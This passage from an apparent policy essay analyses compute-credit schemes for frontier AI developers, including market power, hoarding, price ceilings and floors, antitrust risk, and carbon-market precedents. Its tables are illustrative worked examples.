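So far the developers have taken the credit price as given. With perhaps half a dozen frontier developers in the market, some of them would notice that their own trades move it. Hahn (1982), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, published in a journal in 1984, was the first to model this formally. One large firm announces how many credits it will buy or sell, and a crowd of small firms trades at whatever price results. The large firm knows that each extra credit it sells lowers the price of all the others it is selling,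 so it stops when

P - x × s = V

P is the market price, x is the number of credits the large firm sells (negative if it buys), s is how far the price falls with each extra credit sold, and V is what another credit is worth to the firm. If x is zero, P equals V, as in a competitive market. The large firm distorts the price only if it has to trade, which depends on how many credits it received at the start.

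In the example, the larger developer uses its influence over the price, while the smaller one takes the price as given and represents the price-taking firms in Hahn's model. The cap is 15.

| Free credits to the larger developer | Its trade if it ignores its influence | Its trade if it uses it | Credit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buys 10 | buys 7.9 | 0.010 |
| 7.5 | buys 2.5 | buys 1.7 | 0.020 |
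| 10 | none | none | 0.030 |
| 12 | sells 2 | sells 1.0 | 0.054 |

If the larger developer held all 15 credits, it would sell almost none of them, at an almost unlimited price, because in this example nobody can do without compute. The sensible allocation is 10 credits to the larger developer and 5 to the smaller, but trading was supposed to find that split. A regulator that worries mostly about the largest research programme might prefer the first row, where the larger developer limits itself to 7.9 units to keep the price of credits down.

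Theory is weaker when a market has several large traders. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, surveys attempts to model this case and finds none entirely satisfactory, though most predict less trading than is efficient. Its results on banking are clearer. In a numerical example with a stock of bankable permits, a large seller that starts with the whole stock pushes the opening price 55% above the competitive level. A large buyer that starts with none lowers the opening price by only about 4%, because other permit holders know it will need to buy more later and hold on to their permits.

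Real permit markets offer little evidence of manipulation. In the US sulphur dioxide programme, four firms received 43% of the allowances for 1995 to 1999, and two studies that Montero reviews found no sign that the firms had moved the price. In RECLAIM, the Los Angeles area's market, some facilities held more credits than a competitive model predicts, and nobody has established why. But *Strategic Manipulation of Pollution Permit Markets* reports a laboratory experiment in which a dominant firm repeatedly held licences it could have put to better use, partly to push competitors out of the product market.

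### Starving a rival of credits

Power companies mostly want cheap allowances. A frontier developer might also want its competitors to train less, which gives it a reason to overpay.

Suppose six identical developers, each with A = 1, bid for 30 credits. If they bid what credits are worth to them, the price is 0.03 and each gets 5. If one bids high enough to win 10, the other five share 20 and the price rises to 0.0525. The rivals each run a fifth less compute and pay more for it. The high bidder spends 0.525 on credits instead of 0.15 and gains 0.05, after chip costs, from running 5 more units. Its net loss is 0.325, about twice its normal spending on credits. Holding its rivals to 2 units each would cost much more, since it would need 20 credits at 0.24. A company that expected the winner of the race to take most of the market might still pay to win 10 credits, especially if a rival's training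 run was a few credits short.

A rule that cancels idle credits would miss the milder version, since the aggressor is running all 10 units. Trading records might not reveal it either. In one case Montero analyzes, a dominant firm has power over both the permit and product markets. Both prices rise above competitive levels, but the firm trades no permits, just as it would under perfect competition. A limit on how many credits one company may hold would work better, and would also act as a quota on the biggest developer.

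Montero proposed an auction that removes the incentive to bid low. Each bidder gets a rebate, so it pays only what its credits would have been worth to the others. In the running example, the larger developer would pay 0.05 for 10 credits and the smaller one 0.083 for 5. That difference would be hard to defend in public. The auction also wouldn't stop a developer from starving its rivals, because a developer that wants its rivals to fail can honestly bid more.

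### Selling to anyone at a fixed price

An administered price removes the motive for hoarding if the authority sells without limit, because rivals can still buy credits for 0.03 however many one developer buys. If the authority fixes the price but rations the credits, hoarding costs less than in an auction, because buying up the stock doesn't raise the price.

A fixed price still favours whoever has the most cash. Two developers with A = 1, one rich and one with only 0.10 to spend, both run 10 units without a charge. A charge of 0.03 raises the full cost to 0.04 per unit, so the rich one runs 5 units and the poor one can afford only 2.5. An auction that cleared at 0.03 would have the same effect, but free credits would help the poor developer, which could use or sell them. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised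 well over $100 billion.

Permits have one advantage over a tax when the market for the finished product is uncompetitive. *Prices vs. Quantities: Environmental Regulation and Imperfect Competition* (Mansur, 2007) studied power companies in the mid-Atlantic states that held back electricity to raise its price. This also cut their pollution, which lowered the permit price by 48% in the paper's simulation. The lower permit price encouraged companies to produce more. A tax would not have fallen, so the loss from weak competition would have been about 7% greater. Something similar could happen if customer service required compute credits and a dominant developer restricted the service to keep prices up.

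### The antitrust problem

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that their largely public evidence includes Amodei's September essay, rival leaders' same-day replies agreeing with it, and a July statement signed by AI company employees. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI slowdown* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

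Whether such an agreement is legal depends largely on how a court classifies it. Holland & Knight explain that judges treat a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its motive, but weigh benefits against harms if the restraint is part of a legitimate joint project. Companies that invest jointly in safety research while setting their own timetables would therefore be in a stronger legal position than companies that agree to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman saying that the industry does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin safety work.

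A credit market that the companies set up themselves would be a poor way to avoid antitrust liability, because tradable shares of a fixed total look a lot like a cartel's production quotas. A market created by Congress is different, because the limit comes from a law that every company must obey. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

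Antitrust law would still apply to how companies behaved in the credit market. Six bidders could easily agree to bid for 5 credits each at a price near zero. The cap would hold, but the government would lose the auction revenue. Frequent public reports of compute use would help the companies enforce such a deal, since each could see how much compute the others were using. With an administered price there is no auction to rig, although the companies could still lobby together for a lower charge.

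Access to compute has already led to litigation. According to the Russian business site Inc. Russia, eleven consumers sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that its exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI had restricted OpenAI's supply of computing and so raised the price of ChatGPT. Microsoft replied that the partnership promotes competition. A company that held both a rival's credits and its chips would attract even more suspicion.

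### Dearer compute and safety spending

A developer that cuts back has to choose between cutting research on capabilities and cutting research on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that race to build a dangerous technology. Each buys compute at a price and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. These produce

p = B × X_p^β

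s = A × X_s^α × p^(-θ)

Here A and B measure how productive the company is (this A is unrelated to the one in the running example), and s is the odds that it avoids a disaster. A company's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more capable. When the companies are identical, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

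This is because halving both kinds of spending changes a company's safety odds by a factor of (1/2)^(α - θβ). With α and β both 0.5 and θ at 2, odds of 9 to 1 improve to 12.7 to 1, because the weaker model is much easier to make safe. With θ at 0.5 they worsen to 7.6 to 1, because the lost safety work matters more. A charge on all compute could therefore reduce safety if safety research scales well. Jensen and colleagues cite one experiment in which helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly, which is weak evidence either way. A credit scheme that charged only for capabilities work would probably do better, because safety work would become cheaper by comparison, but it would give companies more reason to label capabilities work as safety work.

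Discounts for a single company can backfire too. In the model, a very large discount makes everyone safer because rivals give up competing and the favoured company has room to be careful. A modest discount often increases the danger because it provokes rivals into cutting corners. Helping the company that most fears disaster can be worse than helping its careless competitor, because the competitor is more likely to cut corners when it falls behind. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving many numerical cases, not by proof. The benefit of a very large discount also depends on companies caring only about winning, not about how powerful their models are.

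*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, the researchers' own summary, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety and that a discount for passing a safety audit is probably much better. Christoph's risk multipliers are a discount of that kind.

### Leaving for compute that nobody audits

Developers and their customers can also switch to computing that the regulator can't see. *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026), from the policy think tank RAND, models AI adoption as a choice among governed and ungoverned channels that depends on their relative costs. It aims to identify when changing those costs steers users towards channels that society can monitor, when it achieves little, and when it spreads ungoverned AI faster. A credit price pushes users away from monitored channels, because it makes audited computing more expensive.

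In the running example, the developers' choices depend heavily on whether the credit price is administered or set by the market. Suppose the developers pick whichever compute is cheaper overall, and that before any credits, unaudited compute costs more than audited compute because it is slower, harder to find or further away.

| Situation | Audited and unaudited use at a fixed price of 0.03 | Audited and unaudited use under a cap of 15 |
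|---|---|---|
| Normal demand, unaudited compute costs 0.05 extra | 15 and 0 | 15 and 0 |
| Compute four times as valuable, 0.05 extra | 30 and 0 | 15 and 9.5 |
| Normal demand, 0.02 extra | 0 and 17.3 | 15 and 2.3 |

In the second row, the cap pushes work out of sight because credits would cost 0.15 if that work stayed. In the third row, the fixed price drives all developers away because it doesn't fall as they leave. Under the cap, the price of credits falls to 0.02, which keeps 15 units in view. Real developers wouldn't all switch at once, but an authority setting a fixed price would need to know how cheap the alternatives were.

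The alternatives also tend to get cheaper. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a related RAND study, Sytsma (2026) observes that once a frontier developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it costs less each year. A growing number of people find it worth acquiring, so controls weaken even if the policy stays the same. Raising the cost affects only those who were close to indifferent about acquiring the capability, and only for a limited time. Sytsma would use that time to build defences and to control the other inputs that turn a model into a weapon.

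A brief spike in credit prices is unlikely to cause much building abroad, because new data centres take years to connect to the grid. According to the Economist, a connection takes two years on average in America, three in Britain or India, and about six months longer than that in South Korea or Germany. It also cites an estimate that a nine-month delay hurts a data centre's finances nearly as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill. A spike could still send developers to rent foreign chips that already exist. A high charge that companies expected to last would give them more reason to build.

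### Small developers

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would stifle new companies, because only established ones can afford to comply, and suggests that open-source competitors are the real target. This objection applies less to a per-unit charge than to most regulation, since a company that uses a tenth of the compute pays a tenth of the charge. But if the logging and audits cost each developer in the running example 0.05 a year, they would add a third to the smaller one's credit bill and only a sixth to the larger one's.

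The simplest relief is to exempt a fixed amount for everyone. If the first 2 units were free, each developer would save 0.06 at the fixed price, which matters more to the smaller developer. But the law would have to count affiliated companies together, or companies would split up to collect more exemptions. Under a cap, exempt units would add to the capped total unless the authority issued fewer credits.

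The EU's carbon market reserves some free allowances for new entrants, and a compute authority could do the same so that newcomers didn't have to buy from rivals. Fist and colleagues say that any intervention should, among other things, avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and avoid creating an apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. A market with six traders and no limit on holdings would struggle to meet the second condition.

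### Competition with China

A US credit scheme couldn't charge American labs' Chinese rivals. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese labs recover roughly half of it through distillation. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if American developers halved their compute and the lead shrank in proportion to the doublings, it would fall by a quarter, from 13 months to about 10 before distillation and from 6.5 to about 5 after it. American models would also improve more slowly, so Chinese labs would have less to copy.

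If a Chinese lab started to catch up, American developers would value compute more. A fixed charge would let them use more of it, but a cap would not. For that reason, people who worry mainly about losing to China will tend to prefer the charge, and people who worry about a race will object to it.

A cap is easier to negotiate over, because each side can promise a total that the other can check, whereas a promise to charge 0.03 doesn't fix how much compute developers will use. But either scheme would supply some of the groundwork for an agreement. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries and then repeatedly choose whether to comply with a limit, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that can't monitor its own industry can't prove that it is complying, so the study recommends domestic compute registries, licensing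 and audits. It also finds that verification deters cheating less as both sides come to believe that artificial general intelligence is close, because little time remains to punish a violation.

If the two countries linked their credit markets, Hahn's problem of market power would arise again, with governments as the traders. Montero points out that a country can change the world permit price without trading. A tax on permit exports raises the price, and subsidies for cleaner technology lower it. A government with a large share of the world's compute credits could use similar policies and present the tax as a way to fund safety research.

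## Schemes that combine a fixed price with trading

An authority can issue credits up to a cap, let developers trade them, and still limit how far the price moves. It sets a price ceiling by promising to sell extra credits to anyone at that price. It can also set a price floor by withholding credits that nobody will buy at that price. Trading sets the price between the floor and the ceiling.

The economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a scheme like this in 1976. A company pays a fixed charge for each unit of pollution beyond its licences and receives a smaller fixed payment for each licence it doesn't use. Nobody will pay more for a licence than the charge or sell one for less than the payment, so the charge acts as a price ceiling and the payment as a floor. Christiansen and Smith (2013), in *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty*, credit Roberts and Spence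 with showing that the scheme, with well-chosen numbers, does better than a charge or tradable quotas alone. At worst it matches them, since each is a special case of it. The scheme is a tax if the authority issues no credits up front and sells them all at the ceiling price, and an ordinary cap if the ceiling is so high that nobody ever buys at that price.

### A ceiling after the surge

Suppose the authority in the running example issues 15 credits and sets a price ceiling of 0.08. At normal demand, credits cost 0.03 and the ceiling has no effect. If compute becomes four times as valuable, the price would rise to 0.15 without the ceiling. With the ceiling, developers buy from the authority until another credit is worth only 0.08 to them. Total use is then 6/√(0.01 + 0.08), or 20 units, so the authority sells 5 credits beyond the original 15 and collects 0.40.

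Those 5 units are worth 0.55 to the developers after they pay for chips. Suppose the fifteenth unit does 0.03 of harm and each further unit does 0.01 more than the one before. The table compares three schemes after the surge, leaving out payments for credits, which only move money from developers to the authority.

| Scheme | Total use | Developers' gain over a plain cap | Extra harm | Net gain |
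|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 15, ceiling of 0.08 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Fixed price of 0.03 | 30 | 1.05 | 1.575 | -0.525 |

The ceiling works so well because 0.08 happens to equal the harm done by the twentieth unit. If compute only doubled in value, credits would cost 0.07, which is below the ceiling, and use would stay at 15 when about 17 would be best. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets*, suggest letting the supply of allowances rise with the price within the auction, so that the bids determine both price and supply. An authority that offered 2 extra credits at 0.05 before selling more at 0.08 would bring use to 17 units.

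### If the cap is a safety limit

Selling the same 5 credits looks much worse if the cap marks a safety limit. Suppose a disaster causing a loss of 1.8 happens at some unknown level of use between 15 and 20 units. Selling the credits would certainly cause the disaster, in return for a gain of 0.55. The scheme also doesn't limit use to 20 units. If compute became nine times as valuable, developers would buy credits at 0.08 until they were using 30 units.

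Fell, Burtraw and colleagues (2012), in *Soft and hard price collars in a cap-and-trade system*, distinguish this "hard" ceiling, with no limit on extra allowances, from a "soft" one, where the authority sells only a fixed reserve. With a reserve of 5 credits, the ninefold surge would leave use at 20 units and push the price to about 0.19. A big enough surge therefore pushes the price above a soft ceiling, which is what an authority worried about safety would want, because total use stays capped. The authority could choose the number of credits it normally issues on economic grounds, and set the reserve so that the two together never exceed the safety limit.

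### Pizer's estimate for the climate

*Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer 1997), a working paper that led to a 2002 journal article, gives the best-known estimate of what a mixed scheme is worth. Pizer simulated the world's economy and climate in thousands of possible futures with different growth, costs and damage. The best carbon tax, which started at about $7 a ton of carbon in 2010, produced an expected gain of $337 billion. The best permit scheme produced $69 billion, and its limit was so loose that it had no effect in more than three quarters of the futures. The best mixed scheme produced only slightly more than the tax.

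Pizer then tested holding emissions at their 1990 level, a target that governments were discussing at the time. The model lets companies buy extra permits from the government at a fixed price.

| Price of an extra permit, per ton of carbon | Expected gain, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| $5 | 181 |
| $20 | 272 |
| $50 | 146 |
| $100 | -287 |
| No extra permits | -3,359 |

Even a price ceiling of $100, many times the best tax, avoided over nine tenths of the loss from the strict target. The target causes that loss when growth is fast and cutting emissions is very expensive, and the ceiling applies only then. In *Collaring Price Volatility in a Carbon Offset Market*, Fell finds a much smaller benefit from a price collar. A plain cap as strict as those in US climate bills of the time might cost about 15% more a year than a collar with the same expected emissions cuts.

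Little of Pizer's $337 billion gain would carry over to compute, because it depends on a year of extra emissions doing hardly any harm. Pizer's political argument applies better. Governments facing very high costs would probably relax a strict target, and companies that expected this might exaggerate their costs. With a published price ceiling, everyone knows in advance how much relief there will be.

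### Why a ceiling needs a floor

A ceiling alone lowers the price that developers expect. If compute is equally likely to keep its value, quadruple or fall to a quarter, the credit price under a cap of 15 will be 0.03, 0.15 or zero, which averages 0.06. A ceiling of 0.08 cuts the average to about 0.037, so developers have less reason to build anything that saves credits. Burtraw, Palmer and Kahn warn about this effect on investment in *A Symmetric Safety Valve* and recommend pairing the ceiling with a floor. A floor of 0.02 would raise the average to 0.043.

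The economist Cason and co-authors observe that low prices have been a bigger problem in emissions markets than price spikes, so floors have also mattered more often in practice than ceilings. In the example, when compute loses three quarters of its value, a floor of 0.02 cuts use from 15 units to 8.7, and the authority keeps the other 6.3 credits.

If the authority offers the leftover credits again the next year, developers can use them then, so the floor only delays compute use instead of cutting it. In *Managing Allowance Prices in a Cap-and-Trade Program*, the US Congressional Budget Office expected a floor to raise near-term prices but thought it probably wouldn't reduce emissions over the life of a policy that let companies bank allowances. Holders of credits that the authority has given away can also sell them for less than the auction floor, unless the authority promises to buy them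 at that price, which could cost it a lot of money.

### California's price steps

California and Quebec's joint carbon market has every part of this design. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) published the 2026 reserve prices a month before the year began, in its *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025).

| Price per allowance in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| $27.94 | The auctions sell nothing below this price |
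| $39.19 | An auction price this high makes the state offer a reserve sale the next quarter |
| $65.31 | Price of 66.8 million reserve allowances |
| $83.92 | Price of another 89.5 million |
| A higher ceiling price | The state sells as many extra allowances as companies need |

The auction on 18 February 2026 cleared at the floor price of $27.94, according to CARB's *CA-QC Joint Auction Summary Results Report* (2026). By November the price had recovered to $32.88, as the Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026) shows, but this was still well below the level that triggers a reserve sale. California offers a reserve sale each September whatever the price, but CARB's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response* reports that none had ever taken place. The upper price steps are therefore untested, but the floor has held,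 which compares well with the EU's experience in 2007, when allowances became nearly worthless.

The floor didn't prevent arguments about supply either. In 2026 the environmental group EDF pointed out that prices had stayed at or near the floor for a year, and it objected to a proposal to give manufacturers extra allowances from above the cap (EDF 2026).

California takes its reserve allowances from under its cap, as CARB's *Cost Containment Information* explains, so selling them doesn't raise the long-run total. Allowances sold at the price ceiling are additional to the cap, but the regulations, as published by Justia, require the state to spend the proceeds on cutting emissions elsewhere by at least as many tonnes. Under the same regulations, a company can count ceiling allowances towards its obligation only after it has used up its others, which makes it harder to stockpile them before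 the ceiling rises.

A compute authority could copy most of this, but not the promise of matching cuts. California can pay for cuts on farms or in forests, which its cap doesn't cover. Compute outside the authority's scheme is mostly abroad or hidden, so the authority can't verify cuts there. If it instead used the 0.40 collected from 5 extra compute credits to buy back credits from other developers at 0.08 each, use would return to 15 and the price would rise past the ceiling.

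### Adjusting the quantity by rule

The EU's carbon market has no price ceiling or floor. Since 2019 it has had a Market Stability Reserve, which changes the number of allowances for sale according to how many companies have banked. Under the rules adopted in 2023, if the surplus is above 1,096 million allowances, the EU withholds 24% of it from the next year's auctions. If the surplus is between 833 and 1,096 million, the EU withholds whatever exceeds 833 million, so a surplus of about 1.02 billion at the end of 2025 means withholding about 190 million. If the surplus is below 400 million, the EU releases 100 million. It also cancels everything the reserve holds above 400 million. One exception depends on price instead of the surplus. The EU releases 75 million allowances if the price stays for six months above 2.4 times its earlier two-year average.

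Heijmans calls this kind of rule a quantity mechanism and contrasts it with a price mechanism, which adds allowances when the price rises. The EU's rule has probably helped support the price, which roughly tripled in 2018, after governments had agreed to strengthen the reserve, and recovered within months when the pandemic cut demand in 2020. But the reserve works with a delay and doesn't target a particular price, so it didn't prevent the 29% fall in early 2026.

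A quantity rule can also cause problems because it doesn't account for why companies are saving credits. In the earlier banking example, developers saved 5 credits for an expected surge, and the price settled at 0.08 in both years. If the authority withholds 24% of the banked credits, developers lose about 1.3 credits before the year they need them most, and the price rises to 0.088 in both years. An authority trying to keep the price steady would consider this a failure, but one trying to reduce compute use might welcome it.

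### Official prices that the market ignores

Some schemes let companies pay a fixed sum instead of handing in a credit. In two of them, the price of a credit has been quite different from that sum, which people often quote as the price.

Britain's Renewables Obligation, which began in 2002 and closed to new projects in 2017, requires electricity suppliers to hand in certificates for a share of the power they sell. Renewable generators earn the certificates. A supplier that is short pays a buy-out price, which was £30 for each missing certificate in the first year. The regulator shares out the buy-out money among the suppliers in proportion to the certificates they handed in. In the first year, this made a certificate worth about £46, around 50% more than the buy-out price that was supposed to be the ceiling.

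Applying the same rule to the example would leave total use at 20 after the surge, because an extra unit still costs 0.08. The 0.40 in buy-out payments, shared among 15 credits, would add about 0.027 to the value of each, so credits would trade at 0.107. A developer that handed in 10 of the 15 credits would receive two thirds of the payments. If it had received those credits free, the scheme would be paying the largest company because of its size.

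In Alberta, by contrast, the market price was below the official one. The province runs a baseline-and-credit system for large industrial sites, and the baseline is a benchmark for emissions per unit of output. Sites that emit more than this can buy credits or pay into a provincial fund at an official price, which was C$95 a tonne in 2025. Credits traded that year for less than half of that, at times for around C$20.

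Alberta's official price set a maximum for credits but no minimum. Generous benchmarks let sites earn more credits than others needed, companies could save the surplus for later years, and the province limited how much of its bill a site could settle with credits. In 2025 Alberta also froze the official price instead of raising it to C$110 in 2026, which gave companies less reason to stock up on credits. In November 2025 the federal and provincial governments agreed to work towards a minimum credit price of C$130. A compute scheme with lenient baselines would have the same problem. If each developer in the example had a baseline of 10 units, credits would trade at 0.0125 while the official price stayed at 0.08.

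### Calero's layers

Calero thinks trading suits compute less well than carbon because units of compute differ in the harm they do. The alternative in Calero's essay is three layers of limits on each company.

- A hard cap on the total compute that the company uses for research and development in a year, including failed runs and synthetic data.
- A progressive tax on research compute below the cap, starting high enough to spare small companies.
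- A limit on the compute in any single training run.

A company could raise its research cap by getting approval for a safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster gains in capability. Calero relies on an estimate, from one company in one year, that all research uses about ten times as much compute as the final training runs. A limit on those runs alone would therefore not restrict most research on algorithms. The run limit is meant to stop a company from using its whole research allowance on a single enormous model. It also helps prevent mislabelling, since a huge training run is harder to disguise as customer service than hundreds of small experiments.

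To compare this with a tradable cap, suppose each developer in the example gets its first 5 units free. Each further unit costs 0.01 more than the one before, and no developer may use more than 10. The tradable cap has 15 credits, a price floor of 0.02 and a price ceiling of 0.08, at which developers can buy unlimited extra credits.

| Value of compute | Tradable cap: smaller and larger developer | Calero's layers: smaller and larger developer |
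|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 and 10 (total 15) | 6.4 and 9.0 (total 15.4) |
| Four times as high | 6.7 and 13.3 (total 20) | 9.0 and 10 (total 19) |
| Nine times as high | 10 and 20 (total 30) | 10 and 10 (total 20) |
| A quarter | 2.9 and 5.8 (total 8.7) | 5 and 6.4 (total 11.4) |

At normal demand the totals are nearly the same. In a surge, the layers hold back the larger developer, which is an advantage if the biggest research programme is the most dangerous. They cost more for the same total, because the larger developer's last unit is worth about twice as much as the smaller one's and the two can't trade. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, identify the same drawback in charges that rise with each company's pollution. They find that the schedule should be steeper when the authority is less sure about costs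 overall and flatter when it can observe how companies differ. An authority pricing frontier compute would be very unsure about costs, which favours a steeper schedule, but with so few companies it could observe some of the differences, which favours a flatter one. These findings therefore don't determine how steep Calero's tax should be.

The layers also put no limit on the industry as a whole. A third developer would add 10 units of permitted research, and a company could split in two to get a second cap. Calero recognises both problems and suggests counting related companies together, perhaps with a cap for the whole field.

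An approved safety case benefits a developer only when demand for compute surges. At normal demand the larger developer uses 9 units, below its cap of 10, so a higher cap is worth nothing to it. If the value of compute quadruples, raising the cap to 13 is worth about 0.14 to it after subtracting the tax and the cost of chips. Developers would therefore have the strongest reason to seek approval, and to pressure reviewers to grant it, during a surge.

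A tradable cap could also include a limit on the size of a single run. The limit would be more important there, because a developer could buy and bank enough credits for a far larger run than its own yearly allowance would permit.

### Who sets the numbers, and when they change

Neither design would run on its own. The table lists what each would need.

| | Tradable cap with a floor and a ceiling | Calero's layers |
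|---|---|---|
| Numbers to set | Credits per year, floor, ceiling, size of the reserve | Research cap per company, tax schedule, run limit, bonus for a safety case |
| Who sets them | Legislators set the safety limit and the price formula; the authority runs the auctions | Legislators set the starting caps and taxes; the authority adjusts them; technical reviewers judge safety cases |
| What triggers a change | The credit price, for sales from the reserve; safety tests, for the limit itself | Safety tests and measures of how fast AI research is speeding up |
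| How developers get more compute | They pay the ceiling price | They pay the tax up to the cap, then need an approved safety case |

Calero suggests either automatic circuit breakers that tighten the limits when a measure passes a threshold, or a schedule fixed in advance that applies unless somebody overrides it. The measures might include the share of compute going to internal research, or how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity. Calero wants caps that rise gradually through the period when safety work is most useful, because a short pause beforehand only delays that period.

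Mehta proposes a more formal trigger, borrowed from bank regulation. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast the leading companies' risk-weighted compute was growing, over a window of weeks to a few quarters. The authority would have to respond publicly to the index but could choose its response. If a model crossed a danger threshold announced in advance, the controls would tighten immediately. Mehta's candidates to run the scheme in the US are two parts of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the standards agency's AI testing centre. Neither currently has the legal power to do so, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot.

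A price trigger and a danger trigger can require opposite actions. If a new training method quadrupled the value of compute, the price of credits would rise to the ceiling and the authority would sell more of them. But the method would also raise Mehta's index, and the authority would then be supposed to tighten supply. In carbon markets, a high price is mostly a sign of high costs, so releasing allowances is reasonable. In AI, it may also be a sign that each unit has become more dangerous. Reserve sales should therefore stop automatically when a danger trigger is met, and developers should know in advance that this can happen. A delay of a few weeks before each sale would give the authority time to run the tests. Under California's calendar, for example, a February auction that reached the trigger price would have led to a sale on 1 April.

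Extra credits should never be for sale above a safety limit, because a developer's willingness to pay is not evidence that the extra compute is safe. Approval of a safety case is meant to provide that evidence, so it is a better way to let a developer exceed the limit, provided the reviewers are independent. If the danger depends on total compute across developers, the authority should also lower other developers' allowances.

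If the authority refuses to sell more credits, it must rely on the penalty to enforce the limit. In the ninefold surge, with a limit of 20 units, credits would cost about 0.19. The earlier penalty of 0.20, with half of violations caught, deters cheating only up to a credit price of 0.10, so developers would use about 27 units. Adding the make-good rule would deter cheating up to a price of 0.20, just above the cost of credits, if developers expected credits to stay as expensive.
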